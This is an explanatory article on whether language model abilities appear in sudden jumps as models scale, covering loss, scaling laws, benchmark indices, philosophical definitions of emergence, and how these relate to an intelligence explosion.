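# Emergence and the singularity: will machine intelligence advance in sudden jumps?

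## How language models improve with scale, and what a sudden change could mean

Emergence and the singularity are two ideas about how artificial intelligence (AI) might improve suddenly. In machine learning, emergence now means that large models have abilities that smaller models lack and that extrapolation from the smaller models did not predict. The singularity, in its loose everyday sense, is a runaway process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. Some researchers think emergent abilities mostly reflect how people score tests. Others expect AI research to run short of computing power or easy discoveries well before a runaway process begins.

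Most of the evidence in both disputes comes from a few measurements that developers and outside researchers make of language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Predicting the next word

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. It is essentially a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. They start out random. Training adjusts them to make the desired output more likely, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its guide to emergent abilities. Trained models pick up the rules of grammar and facts such as that apples grow on trees, without anyone typing them in.

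Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its loss on the next word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss for a whole test text is the average over all its tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6, so a lower loss means better prediction. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

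In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that training a predictor on a huge body of text supplies the intelligence that other techniques merely harness. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. This means that the typical probability the model gave to the right token (strictly, the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40%. Much of the argument about emergence concerns how such seemingly small changes in loss affect what a model can do. The figures also depend on the test text, which here was OpenAI's own code, and on how a model cuts text into tokens, so losses from different companies' tests are not directly comparable.

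Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, it is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies this rule to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

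### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to model size, data and training compute. The best-known early example comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and plotted the loss of each. With model size well matched to the budget and enough data, loss followed a power law in compute:

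$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here *C* is training compute and *C*<sub>0</sub> is a constant that depends on the text and the tokens. In a power law, multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by a matching factor, wherever on the curve one starts. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. Take a model with a loss of 3.00:

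| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10× | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100× | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 12.0% |

Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. On a chart of loss against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall on a straight line. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from this line at the upper end of the range they tested, though they noted that it must flatten eventually.

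Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a curve to more than 400 models and put the flattening into the formula:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody's next word is fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues also corrected the earlier advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should increase equally, by a little over three times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as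 an existing model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tasks. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a standard reference point, although the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run train a small one for far longer.

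These smooth curves are fitted to data, and they can mislead. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times the compute. The predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. Zhao (2026) also warns, in *From Approximation to Emergence*, that a scaling law may summarise what happens without fully explaining why it happens.

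Smooth improvement can also look sudden because developers train models at only some points on the curve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 160 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2. By the power law above, that increase would lower the loss by about 22%. Users had no model in between to try, so anyone who moved from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have seen all of that improvement at once.

### The second stage of training

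Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which developers then refine in post-training. The most relevant part of post-training here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes good outputs more likely by rewarding them and penalising bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer automatically, so developers can run this process on a large scale. They use it to produce "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The report finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used.

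Pretraining loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). To see the effect of both stages, one has to test what the finished model can do.

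### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a few hundred mathematics problems scored by the share a model gets right. Each benchmark is useful only for a short time, because its results hardly distinguish better models from worse ones when all of them score near zero or near 100%. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a benchmark usually takes one to three years to saturate.

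Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It assumes that each model has one underlying level of ability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, low when its ability is well below the difficulty and high when it is well above. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in ability raises the score most of the way from zero to full marks. Because different models have results on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a statistical fit can place them all on one scale, even models that have no benchmark in common.

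The scale's numbers are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and compares the score to IQ because it is meant to reflect broad ability rather than a particular skill. In theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this follows from the assumed S-curves. It does not show that every ten-point gain changes the world by the same amount. Companies can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates the scores.

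Still, the index captures gains that pretraining loss misses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years apart (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026), while Epoch AI's scores for the two models are about 126 and 152. Claims about whether AI progress was smooth therefore need to specify the measure.

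### Four meanings of "sudden"

If the best models had been gaining a steady ten points a year on the capability index, a chart of their scores over time would show a straight line. People who say that AI might advance suddenly could mean any of four departures from that line.

In a jump, one new model scores far above the trend line, say by 20 points, and its successors keep improving from there at the old rate of ten points a year. The chart then shows two parallel lines with a step between them. In the debate about emergence, the horizontal axis usually shows training compute or model size instead of the date, and a jump appears as a curve that stays flat near zero across many model sizes and then rises steeply.

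In an acceleration, the trend line bends upward and stays steeper, without a step. Epoch AI found this pattern in its own index, where the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year from then to the end of 2025. That estimate is based on only 17 record-setting models, and the speed-up could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The fall in loss can also accelerate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. This is consistent with the smooth scaling laws, which relate loss to compute rather than to time. Faster growth in compute or better training methods would bend the trend over time. Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate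 these two causes.

With few data points, a jump and an acceleration are easy to confuse. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum writer dprkay (2026) fitted different trend lines to a chart of capability scores for Anthropic's models by the evaluation group METR. A jump alone fitted poorly, but a jump when the Mythos models arrived, combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep, fitted quite well.

In an intelligence explosion, each gain in AI ability speeds up the research that produces the next, so progress keeps accelerating until years' worth fits into months or less. A steepening curve is not enough to establish an intelligence explosion, because companies could produce a similar curve for a while by spending more each year. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist raised this kind of doubt, writing that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and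 Anthropic's in late 2025, but that each sped up only once and followed a roughly straight line before and after. nostalgebraist asked why the later change should be attributed to AI helping with AI research when large-scale reinforcement learning might explain both.

A strict singularity goes further, because growth would become infinite at a finite date. Suppose that one ten-point gain takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and that the time keeps halving for ever. The gains would then grow without limit as the 24-month mark approached. If the halving instead stopped once a gain took two weeks, growth would never become infinite, but it would still be an intelligence explosion by any ordinary standard. Physical limits would presumably stop the halving at some point, which is a good objection to a strict singularity but a much weaker one to an explosion.

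By definition, an explosion is one kind of acceleration, and a strict singularity requires the pace to keep rising without limit. Jumps are logically independent of all three. Suppose that models below a certain size cannot add three-digit numbers and models above it can. That would be an abrupt new ability, but it would not cause an explosion if human researchers went on building each generation at the usual rate. An explosion could also happen without jumps. AI tools might make research 10% faster this quarter and 20% faster the next, while the interval between models shrank from a year to a week. Progress over time would then explode, even if each model were only slightly better than the one before and every benchmark rose without a break.

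The dispute over emergence concerns sudden jumps in ability, while the dispute over the singularity concerns AI progress that speeds itself up. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. But if the ability to do AI research arrived in a jump, an intelligence explosion could begin with very little warning from earlier models.

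## What emergence means in science and in machine learning

Researchers who report sudden new abilities in language models usually call them emergent. Philosophers and physicists had already used that word for more than a century, mostly to describe a relation between a whole and its parts, and few of their definitions involve speed.

### Wholes that do not follow from their parts

In 1843 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, distinguished two ways in which causes combine. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where the two forces would have taken it one after the other, so anyone who knows the separate effects can add them up. Chemical effects can't be added this way. Hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds fires, but water does neither, and Mill thought only experiment could reveal what a new chemical combination would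 do. He called the laws that appear only in such combinations "heteropathic". George Henry Lewes introduced the word "emergent" in the 1870s.

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1925) defined emergence strictly in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*. A property of a whole is emergent if nobody could deduce it, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of the parts on their own or in other arrangements. A clock has no emergent behaviour, because someone who had never seen one could work out what it does from its construction and the general laws of mechanics. Silver chloride seemed a better candidate, since chemists could learn its properties only by studying the compound itself, though Broad added "so far as we know". Within a few years quantum mechanics gave physicists a general account of how atoms bond, and chemistry was no longer a good example of emergence.

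David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls this demanding idea strong emergence. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it "are not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Leaving consciousness aside, a language model has no strongly emergent abilities, because anyone with its weights and enough time could work out its answers by arithmetic.

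Most scientists use "emergence" in a weaker sense. Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. This definition depends partly on the observer, since a result that surprises a beginner may be obvious to an expert. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a definition that does not depend on expectations. A large-scale property is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, such as the starting state, "but only by simulation".

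Both philosophers use the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, soon scatters other patterns across the grid. The rules determine whether it will grow for ever, but the only known way to find out is to run the game, which shows that it stops growing after 1,103 steps. By Bedau's definition, most of a language model's abilities, including those that improve smoothly, are probably weakly emergent too, because nobody knows how to work them out from the training procedure without running it.

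### "More Is Different"

Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" made emergence a respectable idea in physics. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. *Fifty years of 'More is different'* quotes the central claim, that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Physicists knew all the laws needed to explain superconductivity, in which a metal carries current without resistance, about 30 years before they explained it. In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) described emergent properties as ones that do not already exist in the underlying system. Wetness is an example, since a single water molecule is neither wet nor dry.

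Some of Anderson's examples are phase transitions, which are abrupt changes such as freezing. This is probably one reason people associate emergence with suddenness. But even these transitions are perfectly sharp only in an idealised, infinitely large system.

A decade later, *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) applied the idea to networks of artificial neurons. Each neuron is on or off and repeatedly updates its state based on signals from the others. With suitable connection strengths, the network settles into whichever stored pattern is closest to its starting state. Such a memory could recover the full reference to a physics paper from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)". The memory is a collective property of the network rather than of any single neuron.

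The capacity of Hopfield's networks grew in proportion to their size, with no critical size to reach. They could store about 0.15 patterns per neuron, so 100 neurons could hold about 15 patterns and 1,000 could hold about 150. A test with a fixed number of patterns can still show a steep rise in accuracy as the network grows. By Hopfield's formula, when a network stores ten patterns, the chance that each pattern is free of errors is about 9% with 50 neurons, 40% with 100 and 92% with 200.

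A flock of starlings is emergent under some of these definitions and not under others. Programmers can reproduce flocking by having each simulated bird keep a little distance from its neighbours, fly in the same direction as they do, and stay close to them. If researchers could learn these rules by watching a few birds, and use them to deduce how a thousand would behave, Broad would not call the flock emergent. Bedau would, if running the simulation was the only way to find out how the flock would split around a tower. Chalmers would call it weakly emergent for anyone who would not have guessed the result from the rules. None of these three definitions depends on whether flocking starts abruptly at some number of birds.

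### Two meanings in machine learning

Some machine-learning researchers call an ability emergent if a model learned it and nobody designed it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report on large general-purpose models, defines emergent behaviour as "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". A language model's grammar is emergent in this sense, even if it improves gradually. Chalmers had earlier proposed a similar definition, in which emergent properties are interesting properties that were not among the designer's goals. His examples included neural networks and an operating system that became overloaded at around 35 users, although that number appeared nowhere in its design.

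The other meaning comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They count an ability as emergent when it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They infer that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. Performance stays close to random guessing until "a certain critical threshold of scale" and then rises well above chance, as they found for tasks such as three-digit addition. They call this a phase transition. Most of the roughly 100 papers that Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci reviewed for their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equated emergence with this kind of abrupt appearance.

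The short definition doesn't require suddenness or unpredictability, though people usually read them into it. An ability could be missing from small models and present in large ones but grow slowly across a dozen sizes in between, and a good forecaster might see it coming. Wei and colleagues add suddenness and unpredictability when they explain the definition. They adapted their more general idea of emergence, in which changes in quantity produce changes in kind, from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt used "emergence" for both gradual and sharp changes and "phase transition" only for sharp ones.

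The older concept does not require suddenness either, though it allows it. Mill imagined a body that expands when heated a little, melts with twice the heat and decomposes with three times as much. A plot of these effects would look much like the charts of Wei and colleagues, but Mill was interested in how the effects differ in kind. He also discussed sugar of lead, whose taste is not the sum of the tastes of its ingredients, and that example involves no threshold.

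The meaning of "unpredictable" has also changed. Broad asked whether anyone could deduce a whole's behaviour from its parts, whereas Wei and colleagues ask whether anyone could forecast a large model's performance from that of smaller ones. Someone could make that forecast without being able to make the deduction, because a straight line through past scores may predict the next score well without explaining anything about the network.

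### The objection from complexity science

Three researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, think this usage leaves out what makes emergence worth studying. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that a system with emergent properties must have a new, much shorter description that still predicts what it will do. For example, tracking a liquid molecule by molecule would require the position and momentum of every particle. Fluid dynamics replaces these with a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass, so engineers can ignore the molecules. Emergence in this sense need not be abrupt. For a language model, the equivalent of fluid dynamics would be a small set of internal variables that explains how the network does a task without reference to its individual weights.

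A rising benchmark score does not show that any such variables exist. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once its final control loop is in place. Its score would jump from zero when a programmer added the loop, but nobody would call the improvement emergent.

Krakauer and colleagues also doubt the comparison with freezing water. Temperature is a single quantity that an experimenter can raise, while greater "scale" can mean more text, more parameters or both. Training also adjusts each parameter individually to fit a huge body of human writing, and nothing comparable happens to water molecules. They therefore distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts produce complex behaviour by themselves, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system absorbs structure from a complex environment. Brains and language models are knowledge-in systems.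 The more fully the training text already contains an ability, the more that ability's appearance in the model resembles programming.

None of this rules out emergence in language models. Krakauer and colleagues name several candidates, including a network that learned from moves in the board game Othello and seems to have formed an internal representation of the board, although they consider the evidence incomplete. Their argument also implies that something new may have formed inside a model even if its score rises smoothly.

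### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues would say that a model has an emergent capability if it performs a task well by means of a new, compressed internal representation. To have emergent intelligence, the model would also have to use such representations to solve a broad range of problems, adapting each representation with small changes. Physicists did this with the inverse square law, which describes gravity, electrostatic forces and the spread of sound. Engineers gave the calculator many capabilities, but it cannot draw analogies between its methods or turn them into new ones.

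In 2025 Krakauer and colleagues judged that language models had emergent capabilities at best. One of their reasons is that people can learn a task in minutes from a spoken instruction, which reorganises activity in the brain, while monkeys need long training to reach the same state. They had seen no equivalent in a language model. This can be challenged, because Wei and colleagues had already described models that could follow instructions for unfamiliar tasks. But Krakauer and colleagues would presumably want evidence that the instruction reorganises the network's internal representation, which good answers alone cannot provide.

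They also make efficiency part of intelligence ("less is more"), so an intelligent system must solve problems quickly, with few ideas and little energy. This reasonably describes what is impressive about human thought, but it is debatable as a definition. A system that could solve almost any problem, but only with enormous amounts of time and energy, would not meet it, though most people would still call that system intelligent.

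### What defenders of the looser usage can reply

Krakauer and colleagues concede that emergence has no single accepted definition. Chalmers suspected that the word covers a family of related ideas, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that it has many reasonable readings before they chose one. Wei and colleagues' definition is much easier to apply than Krakauer and colleagues'. Anyone with scores from a series of models can check whether the small ones lacked an ability, while researchers still know relatively little about what compressed structures language models contain.

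A more important, practical reply is that policymakers need better predictions of what larger models will be able to do, so that they can prepare for the risks. CSET makes this argument and points out that attempts at such predictions have had mixed results. If a new model can break into computer networks and the previous one could not, the people who protect those networks need a warning, whether or not the model has an elegant internal representation of network security.

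This reply works for forecasting, but it does not justify inferring from an unexpected rise in the score that something new formed inside the network. The term "phase transition" makes that inference tempting.

### How to test a claim of emergence

It helps to restate the claim without the word "emergent" and then look for the evidence that the restated claim needs.

| Restated claim | Definition in use | What would count as evidence |
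|---|---|---|
| The model learned the ability and nobody designed it | *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* | Records showing that developers did not program the ability or train specifically for it |
| Small models lack the ability, large ones have it, and extrapolation missed it | Wei and colleagues | Scores from many sizes of similarly trained models, and a forecast from the smaller ones that proved wrong |
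| Nobody could derive the ability without running the system | Bedau | An argument that no shortcut exists, which is more than a failure to find one |
| The network has a new and simpler internal organisation | Krakauer and colleagues, on capability | A few internal variables that predict the model's behaviour, and that change it when researchers alter them |
| The network reuses a few concepts across many kinds of problem | Krakauer and colleagues, on intelligence | Success on unfamiliar problems with little extra effort, using the same internal concepts |
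| Nobody could deduce the ability even from complete knowledge of the parts | Broad; Chalmers on strong emergence | A demonstration that the weights and inputs leave the answers open, which no ordinary program could provide |

Suppose a company announces that the ability to find software flaws "emerged" in its latest model. If the company never trained for it, the ability is emergent in the Stanford report's sense, but it may not have appeared in a sudden jump. Suppose also that the company tested four versions, ending with the new model, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, and that they found 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the flaws. The ability would not be emergent as Wei and colleagues define it, because the first three scores would have predicted the fourth. It could still be emergent as Krakauer and colleagues define it, if researchers found that the model had formed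 a compact internal representation of how programs handle data. Scores of 0%, 0%, 0% and 80% would be good evidence of emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense, but would not show what had changed inside the model.

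## The case that scaling brings sudden new abilities

The idea that language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow took hold in 2022. The best-known observation behind it came from 2020, when OpenAI tested eight sizes of GPT-3 and found that the smaller ones could hardly add three-digit numbers but the largest usually could. Two years later, researchers at Anthropic, Google and elsewhere collected more results of this kind and argued that such unexpected jumps were a general feature of scaling.

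### Smooth loss and surprising abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers can forecast a larger model's loss but not what it will be able to do. In one of its examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. Another example is DeepMind's Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%. The paper also cites Google models that write computer programs. The share of programs that worked rose very little over a hundredfold increase in model size, then went from 6% to 13% when the size doubled. This last example is weaker, since 13% is still a low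 score.

Loss can fall smoothly while abilities jump, because any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts. Suppose that one token in every 100,000 of a test text is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model raises the probability of those tokens from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens would drop from 4.6 to about 0.1, but the loss on the whole text would fall by less than 0.00005, too little to see on a chart. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than the average for a season.

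So a smooth loss curve is not evidence for or against sudden abilities. The comparison with the weather works only if different abilities appear at different model sizes. If thousands appeared at the same size, the average would jump too.

### The survey by Wei and colleagues

A few months later, Wei and colleagues published a paper with their definition of an emergent ability and a survey of earlier results that fitted it. Other works cited the paper more than 5,500 times within four years, according to *Emergence* (2025). One forum writer had argued against the idea that AI will suddenly cross a threshold into general intelligence. In *emergent abilities of large language models linkpost*, this writer still accepted the paper as "strong evidence" of surprising jumps.

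The main results came from five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples before the question without changing the model's weights. For each task, Wei and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy against its training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. They looked for tasks that fit their definition of emergence, where accuracy stayed near chance and then rose steeply.

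Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* later listed the abilities by the model in which each first appeared. The table gives six of them. Its last column compares each model's training compute with that of the next smaller model in the same family.

| Ability | Smallest model that showed it | Training compute (operations) | Compared with the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
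| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2× |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 14× |
| Benefiting from chain-of-thought prompts on maths problems | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5× |
| Answering questions in Persian | PaLM, 62 billion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 8× |
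| Recovering a word from its scrambled letters | LaMDA, 137 billion | 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5× |
| Telling which meaning a word has in context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 9× |

These thresholds mark the point where a model does better than chance, which can be far from mastery. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 still got 92% of three-digit additions wrong. The models are also far apart in size. Wei accepts that accuracy might rise smoothly if someone trained enough sizes in between, but points out that people still couldn't predict the rise from the flat scores below the threshold.

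The total of 137 also includes many results that are hardly independent of each other. Of these, 51 are subjects in the MMLU exam, and 44 of those appeared in the same model, the largest Chinchilla, which used about 66 times as much compute as the next largest.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, is one of the better examples for this view. Small models did worse with it than when they answered directly, while large ones did much better, so anyone who extrapolated from the small models would have concluded that the technique was useless. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, report that the largest models scored 57% with it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Wei also points to tasks on which scores fell across several model sizes before rising sharply, so extrapolating from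 smaller models would have been misleading there too.

The last row of the table shows how such a failure can mislead experts. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at telling which meaning a word had. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded without that change, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

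Wei and colleagues thought that the scale at which an ability appears can vary. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks, including Persian question answering, where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not, although it had fewer parameters and used less training compute than either. They suggested that PaLM's training text, which had more languages and more computer code than LaMDA's, may explain the difference. Similarly, training models to follow written instructions, using tasks phrased as instructions, at first seemed to help only those with about 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design.

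They had only tentative explanations for the thresholds. A problem that takes a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with at least about that many layers. Answering questions from memory may need enough parameters to store the facts. Both ideas are plausible, but neither lets anyone calculate where a threshold will fall.

### BIG-bench and breakthroughs

Almost half of the abilities on Wei's list, 67 of them, came from one benchmark, BIG-bench (short for Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark). Researchers at Google had asked the research community for tasks that would be hard for language models, and 450 people at 132 institutions produced 204, as one of them recounts in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024). One task was to name a film from a row of emojis. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023), the simplest models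 produced nonsense, those of medium complexity guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex model correctly answered *Finding Nemo*.

The BIG-bench team used two measures to describe how scores changed with size. Linearity is high when a score rises steadily, and breakthroughness is high when most of the gain comes in one leap. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reproduce the formula for detecting leaps under the name "emergence score":

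$$B = \frac{\pm\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the score of the *i*-th model in order of size. The numerator is the difference between the best and worst scores, positive if the larger of the two models got the best score. The denominator is the typical change in score from one model to the next. If eight models improve in equal steps, *B* is 7. If the first seven alternate between 1% and 2% and the eighth scores 81%, *B* is 80.

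One weakness of this formula is that flat scores raise *B*, as leaps do. If the first seven scores alternated between 1% and 1.1% instead, *B* would be 800, even though the leap at the end would be almost the same.

Quanta Magazine reports that the team found breakthroughs on about 5% of the tasks. Wei and colleagues got a much higher figure when two of them sorted the tasks by hand, counting 210 in all:

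| Pattern as models grew | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Near chance, then well above it | 67 |
| Smooth improvement | 58 |
| No model better than chance | 45 |
| Something else, or too little data | 40 |

The first row is 32% of the total. The difference is probably mainly because a task could qualify by rising well above chance at some size, even without a dramatic leap. The two methods also classify some individual tasks differently. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists identifying chemical elements as one of BIG-bench's high-breakthroughness tasks, but Wei and colleagues put it among those that improved smoothly. Both methods classify modified arithmetic, a set of arithmetic problems, the same way.

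The BIG-bench team found that tasks with breakthroughs tended to have several steps or components, or scoring rules that give no credit for an answer with a small mistake. Tasks that relied on knowledge or memory improved gradually. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) lists a test of facts from Wikidata, a public database, among the tasks with high linearity. This pattern makes sense because a model can learn facts one at a time, whereas a long calculation fails if any step is wrong.

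Wei and colleagues did not find such a clear pattern. When they grouped the tasks by contributors' keywords, the highest shares of emergent tasks were in areas such as analogies, truthfulness and social reasoning. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share, which surprised them because some of the earliest examples of emergence were in arithmetic. Several of BIG-bench's simple arithmetic tasks had improved smoothly.

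The main objection to this view, foreshadowed by the mention of brittle scoring, is that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jumps. Wei replies that only the right answer to an arithmetic problem is useful. *Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, still uses the 2022 definition of emergence but notes that researchers dispute whether abilities appear suddenly.

### How models do on these tasks now

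The scores above are out of date. Today's leading models easily handle three-digit addition, scrambled words and questions in Persian. A score of 57% on GSM8K was impressive in 2022, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 96.4% in 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

Leading models also came close to full marks on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 of the more difficult BIG-bench tasks, so researchers replaced each task with a harder one. The best models at first averaged between 9.8% and 44.8% on the new version, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* leaderboard, which covers only nine models, now ranks Google's Gemma 4 31B first with 74.4%. That model has about 31 billion parameters, roughly a seventeenth as many as the largest PaLM, so the size at which an ability appears can evidently fall a long way in four years.

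Wei and colleagues suggested that the tasks no model could do were the best candidates for future emergence. In 2022 these included a set of Python programming challenges, sudoku, and finding checkmate in one move. They were right that models would learn to program, and in 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93.7% on a test of writing code. But this does not show that the ability came suddenly, or that scale alone produced it. Developers had also changed the training data and the post-training, and comparing a 2022 model with a 2024 one cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of scale.

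### Why sudden abilities would matter

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei argues for taking emergence seriously. Emergent abilities are hard to predict by extending the performance curves of smaller models, and trainers don't specify them, since they train the model only to predict the next word. The full range of abilities that a model already has is also unknown, because nobody has tested every possible task. Wei expects further scaling to bring more emergent abilities.

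The difficulty of predicting new abilities depends on their appearing abruptly, but the risk of overlooking them does not. A model could improve a little at each size and still acquire an ability that nobody specified or tested for. So even if the critics are right that the jumps come from how tests are scored, developers could still release a model without knowing everything it can do.

The safety worry is that one of these abilities will be dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a harmful ability might be absent from every small model, in which case tests on small models would give no warning. Testing the large model before release helps only if someone thinks of the right test. Commercial incentives make this harder. Because loss is predictable, a company can work out in advance how much general improvement its money will buy, which makes a larger model a safer investment even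 though the company can't predict which specific abilities will come with it.

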